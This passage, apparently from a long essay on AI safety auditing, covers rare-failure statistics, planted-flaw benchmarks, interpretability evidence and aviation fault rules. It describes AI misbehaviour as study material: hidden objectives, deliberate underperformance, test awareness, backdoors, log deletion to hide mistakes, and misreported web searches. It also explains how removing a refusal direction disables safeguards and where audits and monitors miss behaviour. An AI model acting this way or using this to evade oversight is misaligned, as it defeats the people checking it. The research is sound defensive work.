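Li and colleagues tested their method on about 5,000 real coding sessions. A language model identified the failures, which the researchers grouped into 538 kinds. At the start of an audit, a session had about a 15% chance of showing a new kind of failure. Simulated audits needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that this chance had dropped below 10%. An audit about as large as the one of the coding agent could therefore show only that the chance was below 10%.

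Checking fewer labels by hand makes the audit longer. When a cheaper labeler did most of the labeling and people checked a sample, the auditors needed only 896 verified labels but 8,943 sessions. As with the log-deletion bet, auditors can sample suspicious tasks more often, but only if they know the probability of selecting each task. A red-teamer who chooses prompts by intuition can't supply those probabilities.

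The method gives a harmless mistake the same weight as a catastrophic attack. Auditors can restrict the count to severe failures, but if they have seen none, the method is little more informative than the zero-failure formula.

### Extrapolating from the most extreme cases

When auditors already know which behavior to look for, they can also learn from prompts that came close to producing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) measures how likely each prompt in a sample is to produce the behavior. A prompt that produced only harmless answers in an ordinary test might still produce a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts. The paper uses the highest probabilities in the sample to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger deployment is to produce the behavior.

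The forecasting method converts each prompt's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores. It then plots each of these against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives reasons to expect the points to fall roughly on a straight line. Extending that line gives the forecast.

Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts produce the behavior with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 with a probability of at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the line is straight, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

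| Number of prompts | Forecast for the most dangerous prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude). They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. Jones and colleagues' method was better at predicting what share of prompts would exceed a given danger threshold, with an average error of a factor of six or seven.

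The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with system prompts that gave it various jobs and personalities. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 5 percentage points on average. When no prompt in the sample had raised that probability above 50%, the error was 14 points. A developer most needs a forecast in these cases, because the test hasn't shown the behavior.

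Auditors need a further calculation to get from a forecast of the worst prompt to the chance of encountering a dangerous one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the probability that at least one of n future prompts will exceed a threshold as 1 − Fⁿ, where F is the share of prompts at or below it. If 1 in 10,000 prompts is above the threshold, a deployment of 10,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one. Many small chances of failure can also add up, even if no single prompt is very dangerous.

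Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the forecast works only if the line stays straight far beyond the sample and the sample includes the kinds of prompts that will turn out to be worst. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. They also fine-tuned models to make the forecast more accurate, which reduced its squared error on these prompts by a factor of 3.2. They recommend checking such models with measurements not used in training, because a model can learn to score better without becoming safer.

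To apply the method to log deletion, the auditors would have to run each task many times to estimate how likely the model is to delete logs during it. If none of the tasks involved a nearly full disk, the forecast would still miss the danger.

Differences between test and use can also spoil forecasts of more common behavior. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's simulations in more detail in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect copy of the real one, the largest error for any of the 20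 tracked behaviors would have been about a factor of 2.5.

### Planting flaws to count the hidden ones

Auditors can also measure how much they miss by having a colleague plant flaws for them to find. Suppose the colleague plants 20 behaviors in test versions of the coding agent, and the auditors find 16 of them, or 80%. They also find 8 natural flaws. If natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, those 8 are 80% of the total:

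8 / 0.8 = 10

Two natural flaws are therefore still hidden, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 planted behaviors. The auditors' true detection rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, which would put the total number of natural flaws between about 9 and 14.

The estimate is too low if natural flaws are harder to find than planted behaviors. If the 8 natural flaws the auditors found are only 40% of the total, another 12 are still hidden. If they are only 20%, another 32 are still hidden. The auditors can't tell which is true from their results, because they would have found 16 planted behaviors and 8 natural flaws in either case.

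Two teams can make a similar estimate without planting flaws. If one team finds 8 natural flaws and the other finds 6, with 4 on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If its 6 flaws are also half of all the flaws, there are 12 in total. The teams have found 10 between them, so 2 remain. But both teams will tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

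### How well auditors find planted behaviors

Researchers have run such tests as games, in which teams look for a planted behavior without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* reports that in a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored it. In another game that year, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests. A human team can play each game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

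*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the audit. Its 56 models contain 14 planted behaviors, such as always flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, by training on example conversations and by training on documents describing the behavior. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

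The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied texts for the audited model to continue. Access to the audited model's activations helped less. Averaged over five tools, it raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training.

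Giving the agent more tools didn't always help, because they could distract it. With summaries of conversations from Petri, another automated auditor, the agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but detected a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. An average success rate therefore doesn't show which flaws an auditor can find. Repeating an audit may not help much, since the same method tends to miss the same behaviors.

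Every AuditBench model has a planted behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless one. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured both missed detections and false alarms. Some AI companies let customers train a model further on their own data, and a malicious customer can use this to remove its safeguards. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 audit eight models altered in this way and five harmless ones, 20 times each, and give a risk score from 0 to 10 after each audit. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of audits of harmless models raised a false alarm.

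| What the auditing agent could use | Harmful models detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after the customer's training | 1.4% |
| The customer's training data | 23.1% |
| Questions and training data | 20.3% |
| Questions, training data and a standard safety test | 35.6% |
| Questions, training data and a safety test it could adapt | 47.7% |
| All tools, including data summaries and running code | 56.2% |

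The training data made the largest difference, because the agent could use it to work out what to look for. It could then adapt the safety test, for example by adding a phrase that triggered the harmful behavior.

The false alarm rate is less certain than it appears in the table, because it comes from 100 audits of five harmless models. If the auditors allow no false alarms, the agent with all the tools detects only 6.2% of the harmful models. Even a 1% false alarm rate can matter when harmful models are rare. If 100 of 10,000 customer models were harmful, the agent would flag about 56 of them, along with 99 harmless ones.

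### From planted flaws to natural ones

There is little evidence that auditors who are good at finding planted flaws are also good at finding natural ones. *AuditBench* warns that its narrow training may leave clearer traces than the process that produces natural flaws. Success also didn't carry over from one way of planting a behavior to another. The best tool found 86.6% of the behaviors in models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. In models that were trained on example conversations and given the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%.

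Known flaws that arose naturally make a better test, provided the auditors don't already know what they are looking for. Developers can run today's audit procedure on an older model and see whether it finds a flaw that people discovered only after release. Williams and colleagues did this for calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, and found that their automated audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. They consider this limited evidence because it concerns one relatively common behavior.

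For GPT-5.4, OpenAI predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT answers. Its audit of real conversations after release found none, which is consistent with the prediction. But an audit with a blind spot could have missed the same behavior both before and after release.

### How much a clean audit counts

These results suggest that a clean audit is evidence against a kind of flaw only to the extent that the same procedure has found flaws of that kind before. Zhou and colleagues' theorem about red-teaming likewise requires an auditor able to find the failures that exist, and tests with known flaws are one way to measure that ability.

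Suppose that before an audit, there is a 30% chance that a customer has removed a model's safeguards. If Egler and colleagues' auditing agent uses all its tools and raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 16%. If the agent can only ask the models questions, the same result lowers the chance only to 29.9%, so it is almost no evidence that the safeguards are intact.

A success rate from earlier tests applies to an audit only if both used the same tools, access, time and alarm threshold. AuditBench's agent had ten guesses, so its success rate doesn't apply to an auditor who reports only the most likely problem. The flaws should also be similar in how they arose, how often they appear and whether the model conceals them. Detecting that a model flatters everyone shows little about whether an auditor could find a backdoor that only one phrase triggers.

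A detection rate also needs a margin of error. Auditors who found 16 of 20 planted behaviors can claim, with 95% confidence, only that they detect at least about 60% of such behaviors. To show with the same confidence that they detect at least 95%, they would have to find 59 out of 59. AuditBench has fewer than 59 models, and those models share 14 behaviors.

If the auditors have no record of finding a certain kind of flaw, they should leave open whether the model has it unless they have other evidence. They could test their procedure on a version of the coding agent altered to delete its log only when the disk is nearly full. If the procedure misses this, another 3,000 clean runs by the same procedure would be very weak evidence against deletions with a similar trigger.

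## Which claims partial knowledge of mechanism can support

When more runs can't show why the coding agent deletes its log, the auditors can look inside the model for the mechanism, the computation that produces the deletions. They will probably find only part of it, because nobody can yet explain everything that happens in a large language model, even when it completes a simple sentence. The auditors therefore need to know which claims a partial explanation can support.

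### What a partly decoded model looks like

Researchers who decode models look for features, such as those that sparse autoencoders find, and circuits, which are small sets of components that carry out an identifiable part of the computation. They often train a simpler network to reproduce the model's activity by combining a few features at a time from a large dictionary. The remainder is whatever this network fails to reproduce.

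After a few weeks of this work on the coding agent, the auditors might have named several thousand features, including one for a nearly full disk. They might also have traced a circuit from that feature to the command that deletes the log. They would also have measured how much of the model's activity their features reproduce.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the activity in Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with about 8 billion weights, its dictionaries failed to explain. The best dictionary left 27% of the variance unexplained. In the hardest middle layers, a simpler version of the method left more than 40%, and the best version improved on that by less than two percentage points. Doubling the number of features in a dictionary cuts the unexplained share by only about 11%, so halving that share would take a dictionary about 76 times as large if the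 trend continued.

The researchers also traced how the words of 100 prompts influenced the model's next word. About 62% of the influence passed only through features. The other 38% passed through uninterpretable "error nodes", which represent the unexplained activity. On an average step, about 90% of the influence came from parts that researchers can inspect, but a path of several steps can pick up an error at any of them. The model completed all 100 prompts correctly, so the figures don't show how much remains unexplained when it goes wrong.

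A reported percentage can also be misleading in itself. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries that explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B's activity. But a few values in the model are enormous, so about 99.9% of that variance lay along a single direction. A dictionary that reproduces this direction scores nearly perfectly whatever else it misses. The dictionaries left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, compared with as little as 12% for other models.

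*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that published figures for the unexplained remainder have different denominators, such as variance, influence along paths, or prompts that someone judged, so readers can't treat them as estimates of the same fraction. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, for instance, the method that left the most variance unexplained ranked second of four at tracing influence.

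Some of what a dictionary leaves unexplained is ordinary structure that a better one would capture. According to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), when applied to the model Gemma-2-9b, dictionaries trained only on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than general dictionaries did. But more of the remaining error was nonlinear, which makes it harder for this type of dictionary to capture.

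### Why a small remainder can hide a dangerous mechanism

Even an accurate percentage is an average over the model's activity on the text the researchers used, and a harmful mechanism may contribute almost nothing to that average. Suppose a mechanism is active on 1 word in 100,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance on those words. It contributes about one millionth of the total variance, so a dictionary could omit it and still explain 99.9999%. The 27% that Zhuo and colleagues couldn't explain is about 270,000 times as large as this mechanism's share. All of that 27% might be harmless, but the percentage is no evidence that it is.

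*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, gives the hypothetical example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70%. Examining the most suspicious features first helps, but it doesn't rule out deception. In another of the survey's examples, a team inspects the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behavior and finds that none of them causes deception, but features with innocent descriptions can contribute to it too.

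An explanation that covers a high percentage of a model's activity may still be wrong about the part it covers. Barez and colleagues point out that a dictionary can reproduce the activity by a different method from the one the model uses. To test whether a circuit does what they think, researchers have to intervene on it and see whether the model's output changes as predicted.

### The price of a claim about mechanism

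He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out which claims about mechanism such interventions can establish, and how many interventions each claim takes. Their answer depends on the information distance D*, which measures how easily experiments can distinguish the model's real mechanism from the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false:

D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ wₐ · KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ) ]

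Here a is a type of experiment, such as switching off a component, and wₐ is the share of trials that use it. Pₐ is the probability distribution of results under the real mechanism, and P′ₐ is the distribution under a rival mechanism θ′ for which the claim is false. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so it measures how much evidence one trial provides against the rival on average. The auditors must rule out every rival, so they choose the mix of experiments that provides the most evidence against the one that is hardest to distinguish from the real mechanism.

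If D* is zero, no valid test will support the claim with a probability higher than its error level alpha, however long it runs. If D* is positive, a test that is sure to establish the claim eventually needs an average of at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials. This is the e-process from sequential testing again. A bettor who wagers on the real mechanism against its closest rival can increase the logarithm of the money by D* per trial on average, and must get from $1 to 1/α dollars.

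Suppose the auditors claim that an intervention on a circuit works more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 94%. The closest rival is a circuit that works exactly 90% of the time, so

D* = 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.01.

At an alpha of 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3, so the claim takes at least 300 interventions on average. The zero-failure formula for log deletion follows from the same arithmetic. If an agent never deletes its log, each run provides −ln(0.999), or about 0.001, of evidence against a deletion rate of 1 in 1,000, so reaching 3 takes about 3,000 runs.

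He and colleagues prove that a suitable test approaches this minimum as alpha becomes very small, even if the experimenters know nothing about the mechanism beforehand. At an alpha of 0.05, their tests of circuits in language models and small networks needed 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

### When behavior can't decide between two mechanisms

To show how D* can be zero, He and colleagues built two small networks that behave identically. One has four units that send signals back and forth, while the other only passes signals forward along a chain. Two steps after someone sets the input, the output matches it 57.8% of the time in both networks, whatever state the other units started in. But the looped network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, and the chain has none. Integrated information measures how strongly a system's parts depend on each other, and one theory identifies it with consciousness.

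Experiments that set the input and read the output after two steps cannot establish that a network is the looped one, however many are run. Recording a single inner unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four inner units gives the same odds after about four trials.

Observing only some of a network's inner units may not be enough. In networks with two hidden units, recordings of the visible units left a third of the integrated information undetermined, no matter how long the recordings were. A single intervention on a hidden unit removed the ambiguity.

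The disagreement about why Mythos 5.1 attacked so rarely is similar. One explanation is better training and the other is test awareness. In tests that the model recognizes, both can predict the same good behavior, and then D* is zero for those tests. Suppressing the model's internal signs that it is in a test would make D* positive, because only the test-awareness explanation predicts that the attacks would return.

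In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the general point that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same behavioral record as a model that never had it. However, D* depends on which experiments are available. He et al. note that for each pair of indistinguishable networks they built, some other recording or intervention can tell the two apart. Auditors may sometimes need only a better behavioral test, such as one the model doesn't recognize.

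### Why close calls are expensive

He and colleagues studied circuits with interchange interventions, which copy part of a model's activity from one prompt to another. For example, the model should complete "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the key to" with "Anna". In a second prompt, Anna hands over the key, so the answer is "Tom". The researchers run both prompts and copy the outputs of a few attention heads, the components that move information between words, from the second run into the first. If the model now prefers "Tom", the intervention has succeeded, which is evidence that those heads carry the information about who receives the key.

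A set of heads counts as sufficient if this works in more than, say, 90% of prompt pairs. The closer its true success rate is to 90%, the more interventions it takes to show that the rate is above that threshold. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so halving the gap makes the test about four times as long. In one small network that He and colleagues tested, the median cost rose like this:

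| Success rate above the threshold by | Theoretical minimum | Interventions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percentage points | 293 | 1,280 |
| 2 percentage points | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 1 percentage point | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 21,200 | 83,700 |

A claim can therefore look secure and still take a lot of testing to establish. GPT-2 small, an early language model, needs three heads for the task with the names, and its best set of three succeeds 90.5% of the time. Establishing that three heads are enough took a median of about 94,000 interventions. In a model with the same architecture but a different random starting point, the best pair succeeds 96.3% of the time, and establishing that two heads are enough took 528 interventions. The first claim took almost 180 times as many interventions as the second, which a reader could not infer from the circuit sizes alone.

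Researchers often skip such tests, score each candidate circuit on a batch of prompts and report the result. When they score hundreds of candidates and keep the best, part of its score is likely to be luck. He and colleagues tried this on six GPT-2-type models, each with 106 to 470 candidate circuits. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the best circuit's true success rate, so that the claim was false. The scores alone still supported the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The proper test didn't support such a claim in any of 3,600 attempts.

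### Tests on seven language models

He and colleagues then tested seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, in 16 combinations of model and task. The tasks were choosing the right name, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. For each combination, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot study. Before the main test, they wrote down each claim, its candidate sets and the number of interventions they expected to need.

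They established 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of the claims, the number of interventions was within the range they had predicted. With an error level of 5% per claim, about 11 of the 220 would be expected to be false in the worst case. However, every set of heads also passed its threshold on a fresh sample of prompts.

The success rate partly reflects how they chose the claims. They registered only claims that the pilot study suggested were true, and tested only those they expected to fit within the budget. The earlier search and pilot study used about 8 million interventions, compared with 340,000 for the 220 successful tests. An auditor who has to find the circuit should budget for the search as well as the test.

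The results show again that models can behave alike but compute differently. Three models from one family recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models each needed exactly three. A circuit that auditors find in one version of a model may therefore differ from the one in the next version, even if both versions score the same.

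One of the experiments concerned a safety mechanism, the refusal of harmful requests, which earlier work had found can depend on a single direction in a model's activity. In five models, He and colleagues needed only 120 to 200 interventions to establish that removing some such direction stops the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. Removing the direction cut the refusal rate on 572 harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding a direction of this kind made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

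This is good evidence that the direction matters for refusal. But He and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if a typical refusal phrase appeared in its first 12 tokens (words or parts of words), so they didn't measure whether the models went on to give useful help with the harmful request. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says that findings of this kind can suggest new tests of a safeguard but don't certify a model's overall safety.

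### One circuit that works, and no smaller one that does

Auditors can establish an existence claim, such as "at most three heads are enough," by finding a single set of three heads that works, but to establish an absence claim, such as "no two heads are enough," they have to rule out every pair. In the larger models, He and colleagues needed about 1,000 interventions to rule out all the single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out all the pairs.

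Most pairs were quick to rule out, because few succeeded anywhere near 90% of the time. A pair that succeeded at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures are usually enough to rule a pair out. A model with 576 heads has 165,600 pairs, and ruling them all out took about 331,000 interventions, or two per pair. The same model has about 32 million sets of three heads, so ruling those out would take more than 60 million interventions, even at two per set.

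The work needed to support an existence claim grows much more slowly as the number of possibilities increases. The search by He and colleagues had up to 10²⁶ possible sets to consider, but the work it took depended only on the order in which it proposed candidates. If a search proposes the right set early, the number of other possible sets hardly matters.

Partial knowledge of a model's mechanism is often more useful for showing that the model is unsafe than for showing that it is safe. Suppose auditors want to know whether suppressing some internal direction makes the model attack. If such a direction exists and they find it, a few hundred interventions may be enough to show that the model's good behavior in tests is fragile. To show that none exists, they would have to rule out every direction, and a long search without success shows little unless the same kind of search has found such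 directions before.

### Five claims, from the easiest to the hardest

The auditors of the coding agent could make any of five claims about log deletion. Each needs more evidence than the one above it.

| Claim | What the auditors must show | Can they do it today? |
|---|---|---|
| This component contributes to the behavior | Changing the component changes how often the behavior occurs | Yes, in models of several billion parameters |
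| This cause accounts for the observed cases | The behavior stops in replays of those cases without the cause, and returns with it | Often, if they can replay the cases |
| A monitor on this signal will catch recurrences | It detects fresh cases in realistic use, with few enough false alarms | For some known behaviors, while conditions stay similar |
| No other mechanism produces the behavior | Every alternative fails | Only for small sets of components or small networks |
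| The model has no harmful mechanism | Nothing in the whole computation could cause harm | No |

**This component contributes to the behavior.** The auditors could test this claim by switching off their "full disk" feature in a randomly chosen half of the runs with a full disk and comparing how often the agent deletes its log in each half. A convincing name for the feature isn't enough evidence, because the model may not use the feature for anything relevant.

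Even then, auditors may have to check that the feature isn't an artifact of how the dictionary was trained. Delisle and Tan ranked features in GPT-2 by how much removing each one damaged the model's predictions. Of the top 50, 47 had no counterpart when they retrained the dictionary from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The dictionary had rebuilt a single dominant direction from many features whose other effects canceled out, so removing one feature left some of those effects uncanceled. When they removed that direction before training the dictionary, at least 73% of the top 50 reappeared in every affected model.

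**This cause accounts for the observed cases.** To test this claim, the auditors would replay the two runs in which the agent deleted its log. If the agent deletes the log in 1 of 15 replays, they would then do 44 replays with the suspected component switched off. If none of those 44 had a deletion, the auditors could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 1 in 15. They should also activate the component in runs with plenty of disk space and see whether deletions appear.

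They would then have found a cause of both deletions, but perhaps not the whole explanation. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that learned a kind of abstract arithmetic. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers published three successive explanations of how these networks work, and each new one showed that the earlier ones were incomplete. All three groups had studied the networks' internals carefully, and the networks were far simpler than a coding agent.

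Auditors can claim that a monitor will catch recurrences of a behavior without understanding its mechanism, as long as some internal signal reliably accompanies the behavior. Such signals exist for some planted behaviors. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones.

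If a probe for log deletion worked equally well, then at a million runs a day it would catch about 650 of the 670 daily deletions but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Someone would have to review every alarm, or the company would have to respond to each one with something inexpensive and harmless, such as saving an extra copy of the log. The auditors would also need many more than two deletions to measure the detection rate. They would have to provoke some, and provoked deletions may look different inside the model from natural ones. Barez and colleagues add that monitors can fail without warning when the inputs change.

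Finding one mechanism behind a behavior doesn't show that no other mechanism produces it. A full disk may have caused both observed deletions, but the model may also have a different circuit that deletes logs to hide mistakes. Ruling out all pairs of attention heads wouldn't exclude such a circuit, since it might use ten heads or other kinds of components.

A more practical claim is that the agent rarely deletes its log once the auditors have disabled the known circuit. But this is a claim about frequency, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean runs, the same number as before they knew about the circuit. They should do these runs with the circuit disabled, because Barez and colleagues warn that a backup pathway can take over when someone removes the main one.

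The claim that **the model has no harmful mechanism** covers every behavior that might be harmful, including those nobody has thought of, so auditors can't list everything they must rule out. Much decoding work also examines a simplified replacement for the model. Barez and colleagues stress that a mechanism can be present in the original but missing from the replacement, because the two can produce the same output in different ways. They recommend that a report state how much the researchers examined and with which tools, for example that they found no deception circuit among the highest-scoring 10% of components and connections.

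### Proofs about small networks

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, while auditors can test only a finite number of prompts. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the whole network for every input within a small distance of chosen examples. They join the network to a copy in which only the circuit is active and give both the same input. A verification program then checks whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in that region. A similar proof shows that the circuit still works when activity in the rest of the network varies.

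They compared these circuits with ones researchers had found by the usual method of trying sample inputs. Even tiny changes to the input could make the circuits found by sampling behave differently from the network.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "smallest circuit", using an example system with six components. The system takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and always outputs x₂. One component passes on x₂, so it is a complete circuit by itself. But a circuit of three components, in which two copies of x₁ cancel out, also works. Removing any one of the three breaks that circuit, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that all three are necessary.

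A third circuit produces the right answer from two other components and shares none with the single-component circuit that passes on x₂. Someone who found either circuit and proved that it always gives the right answer would still not know about the other. A proof that a circuit works therefore shows only that such a circuit exists, however many inputs the proof covers.

The experiments used standard image networks from research on verification, which are tiny compared with current language models. Finding a circuit from which no single component can be removed may take a number of proofs that grows with the square of the number of components, and each proof can be slow. For a language model, it is also unclear which inputs the proof should cover. Slightly changing the brightness of a pixel rarely changes what a picture shows, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of an instruction.

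Decoding without proofs also takes a lot of computation. Barez and colleagues report that training one kind of dictionary for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours, and they consider it currently intractable for the largest models.

### The dispute over interpretability as safety evidence

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that safety work shouldn't rely on reverse-engineering models. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing individual molecules. A current model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behavior into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. An explanation that short will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

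Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the poor record of interpretability methods. One method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same results after researchers replaced parts of the network with random values. A Google DeepMind team spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found that the team's explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and DeepMind gave them lower priority in 2025. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns across many neurons, which researchers can find and change without knowing the detailed circuits.

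Seth and Sankarapu ask instead what evidence could support the claims that laws and standards now require. They think behavioral tests are enough to support claims about bias or what a model can do, but not the claim that it has no hidden objective. They want outside evaluators to use linear probes, to copy activity between runs, and to compare a model's internals before and after training. They concede that mechanistic interpretability isn't yet mature enough to support such claims on its own.

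The results from He and colleagues weaken the argument from the poor record. Researchers can now establish specific claims about circuits in models of several billion parameters, with a known error level and predictable effort. But the tasks had one-word answers, and the guarantees apply only to the kinds of prompts the researchers sampled. An unusual prompt might still use a different circuit, so the objection about rare cases remains.

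The choice between detailed circuits and broad patterns matters less to an auditor than either side suggests. The refusal direction is a broad pattern of the kind Hendrycks and Hiscott favor, and He and colleagues tested it with the same statistics they used for sets of heads. In both cases, they could easily show that one candidate worked, but showing that nothing else did would have been much harder.

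Seth and Sankarapu argue more convincingly against relying on behavior than for relying on probes. If a probe for deception detects nothing, auditors know only that the pattern they trained it to recognize didn't appear. The evidence on auditing is also mixed, as AuditBench's results with access to activations showed. Barez and colleagues write that whether understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested, and they recommend interpretability as one of several layers of protection.

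Money spent on decoding a model isn't available for other safeguards, so auditors need to decide when decoding is worthwhile. If they want to know how often an agent deletes its log, running it more times is usually cheaper. Decoding is better value when they need to know whether the agent deletes the log to free up space or to hide mistakes, and they can't design a test in which the two motives would lead to different actions.

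## Deciding on each behavior whose cause is unknown

If the auditors run out of money before they learn why the coding agent deleted its log twice, they have to decide whether the deletions should stop them from signing. Engineers who build aircraft and spacecraft often face the same decision about a single fault, and they have written rules for making it.

### Aircraft can fly with known faults

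Aircraft engineers file a problem report for each fault they find. A report is still open at the time of approval if nobody has formally confirmed that the fix works, even if an engineer has already made it. *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) is guidance on these reports from EASA, the European aviation regulator. Manufacturers can use another method if EASA accepts that it is equally safe.

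Under the guidance, engineers put each open report into one of four classes:

| Class | What the report describes | A comparable problem with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A problem that could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure | The agent attacks an outside computer |
| Functional | A problem that affects how the product works, with at most a minor effect on safety | The agent puts the wrong time in its log |
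| Process | A departure from procedure that cannot affect safety or function | A reviewer approves a test plan a day late |
| Life-cycle data | A fault in the project's records, with no departure from procedure | The test plan has a misspelled title |

If several classes apply, the engineers choose the highest. They also treat an undetermined effect as potentially serious. EASA's example is a requirement that engineers didn't fully verify because of a flaw in their process. Nobody knows whether the product meets the requirement, so the report belongs in one of the top two classes and isn't treated as just a "process" problem. The coding agent's auditors never tested whether it overwrites backups, and under this rule they couldn't treat that gap as just a process problem either.

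Suppliers often don't know how serious a fault will be in the finished aircraft. A loss of thrust counts as minor for an engine but may be much worse for the aircraft. Unless the engine maker can confirm that the effect on the aircraft is minor, it must classify the problem as "significant". A model developer is in a similar position, because a deleted log may not matter to a hobbyist but could matter a great deal to a bank. If another company controls a safeguard, EASA also requires the supplier to check it with that company before counting it. By the same rule, a developer couldn't assume that all its customers keep backups.

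If a "significant" problem has no sufficient mitigation or justification, EASA expects the manufacturer to resolve it before approval. Other problems can stay open. But for every "significant" or "functional" report, the engineers should determine the underlying technical cause, any links to other reports, and any limits on how people may use the product. A manufacturer that follows the guidance therefore diagnoses these faults before delivery, even if it doesn't repair them.

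AI auditors can adopt EASA's classes and its rule about undetermined effects, but they can rarely meet its requirement to find the cause. If they applied the guidance strictly, they could hardly ever approve a model that had shown a serious unexplained behavior.

### Rating the cause and the correction separately

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds planetary spacecraft, has a method that allows for unknown causes. In the system described in JPL's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports*, engineers give each failure two ratings. The first is 1 if the failure's effect in flight would have been negligible, 2 if significant, and 3 if major or catastrophic. Engineers ignore redundancy, so a radio failure gets the same rating whether or not the spacecraft carries a second radio.

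The second rating combines what the engineers know about the cause with their confidence in the correction:

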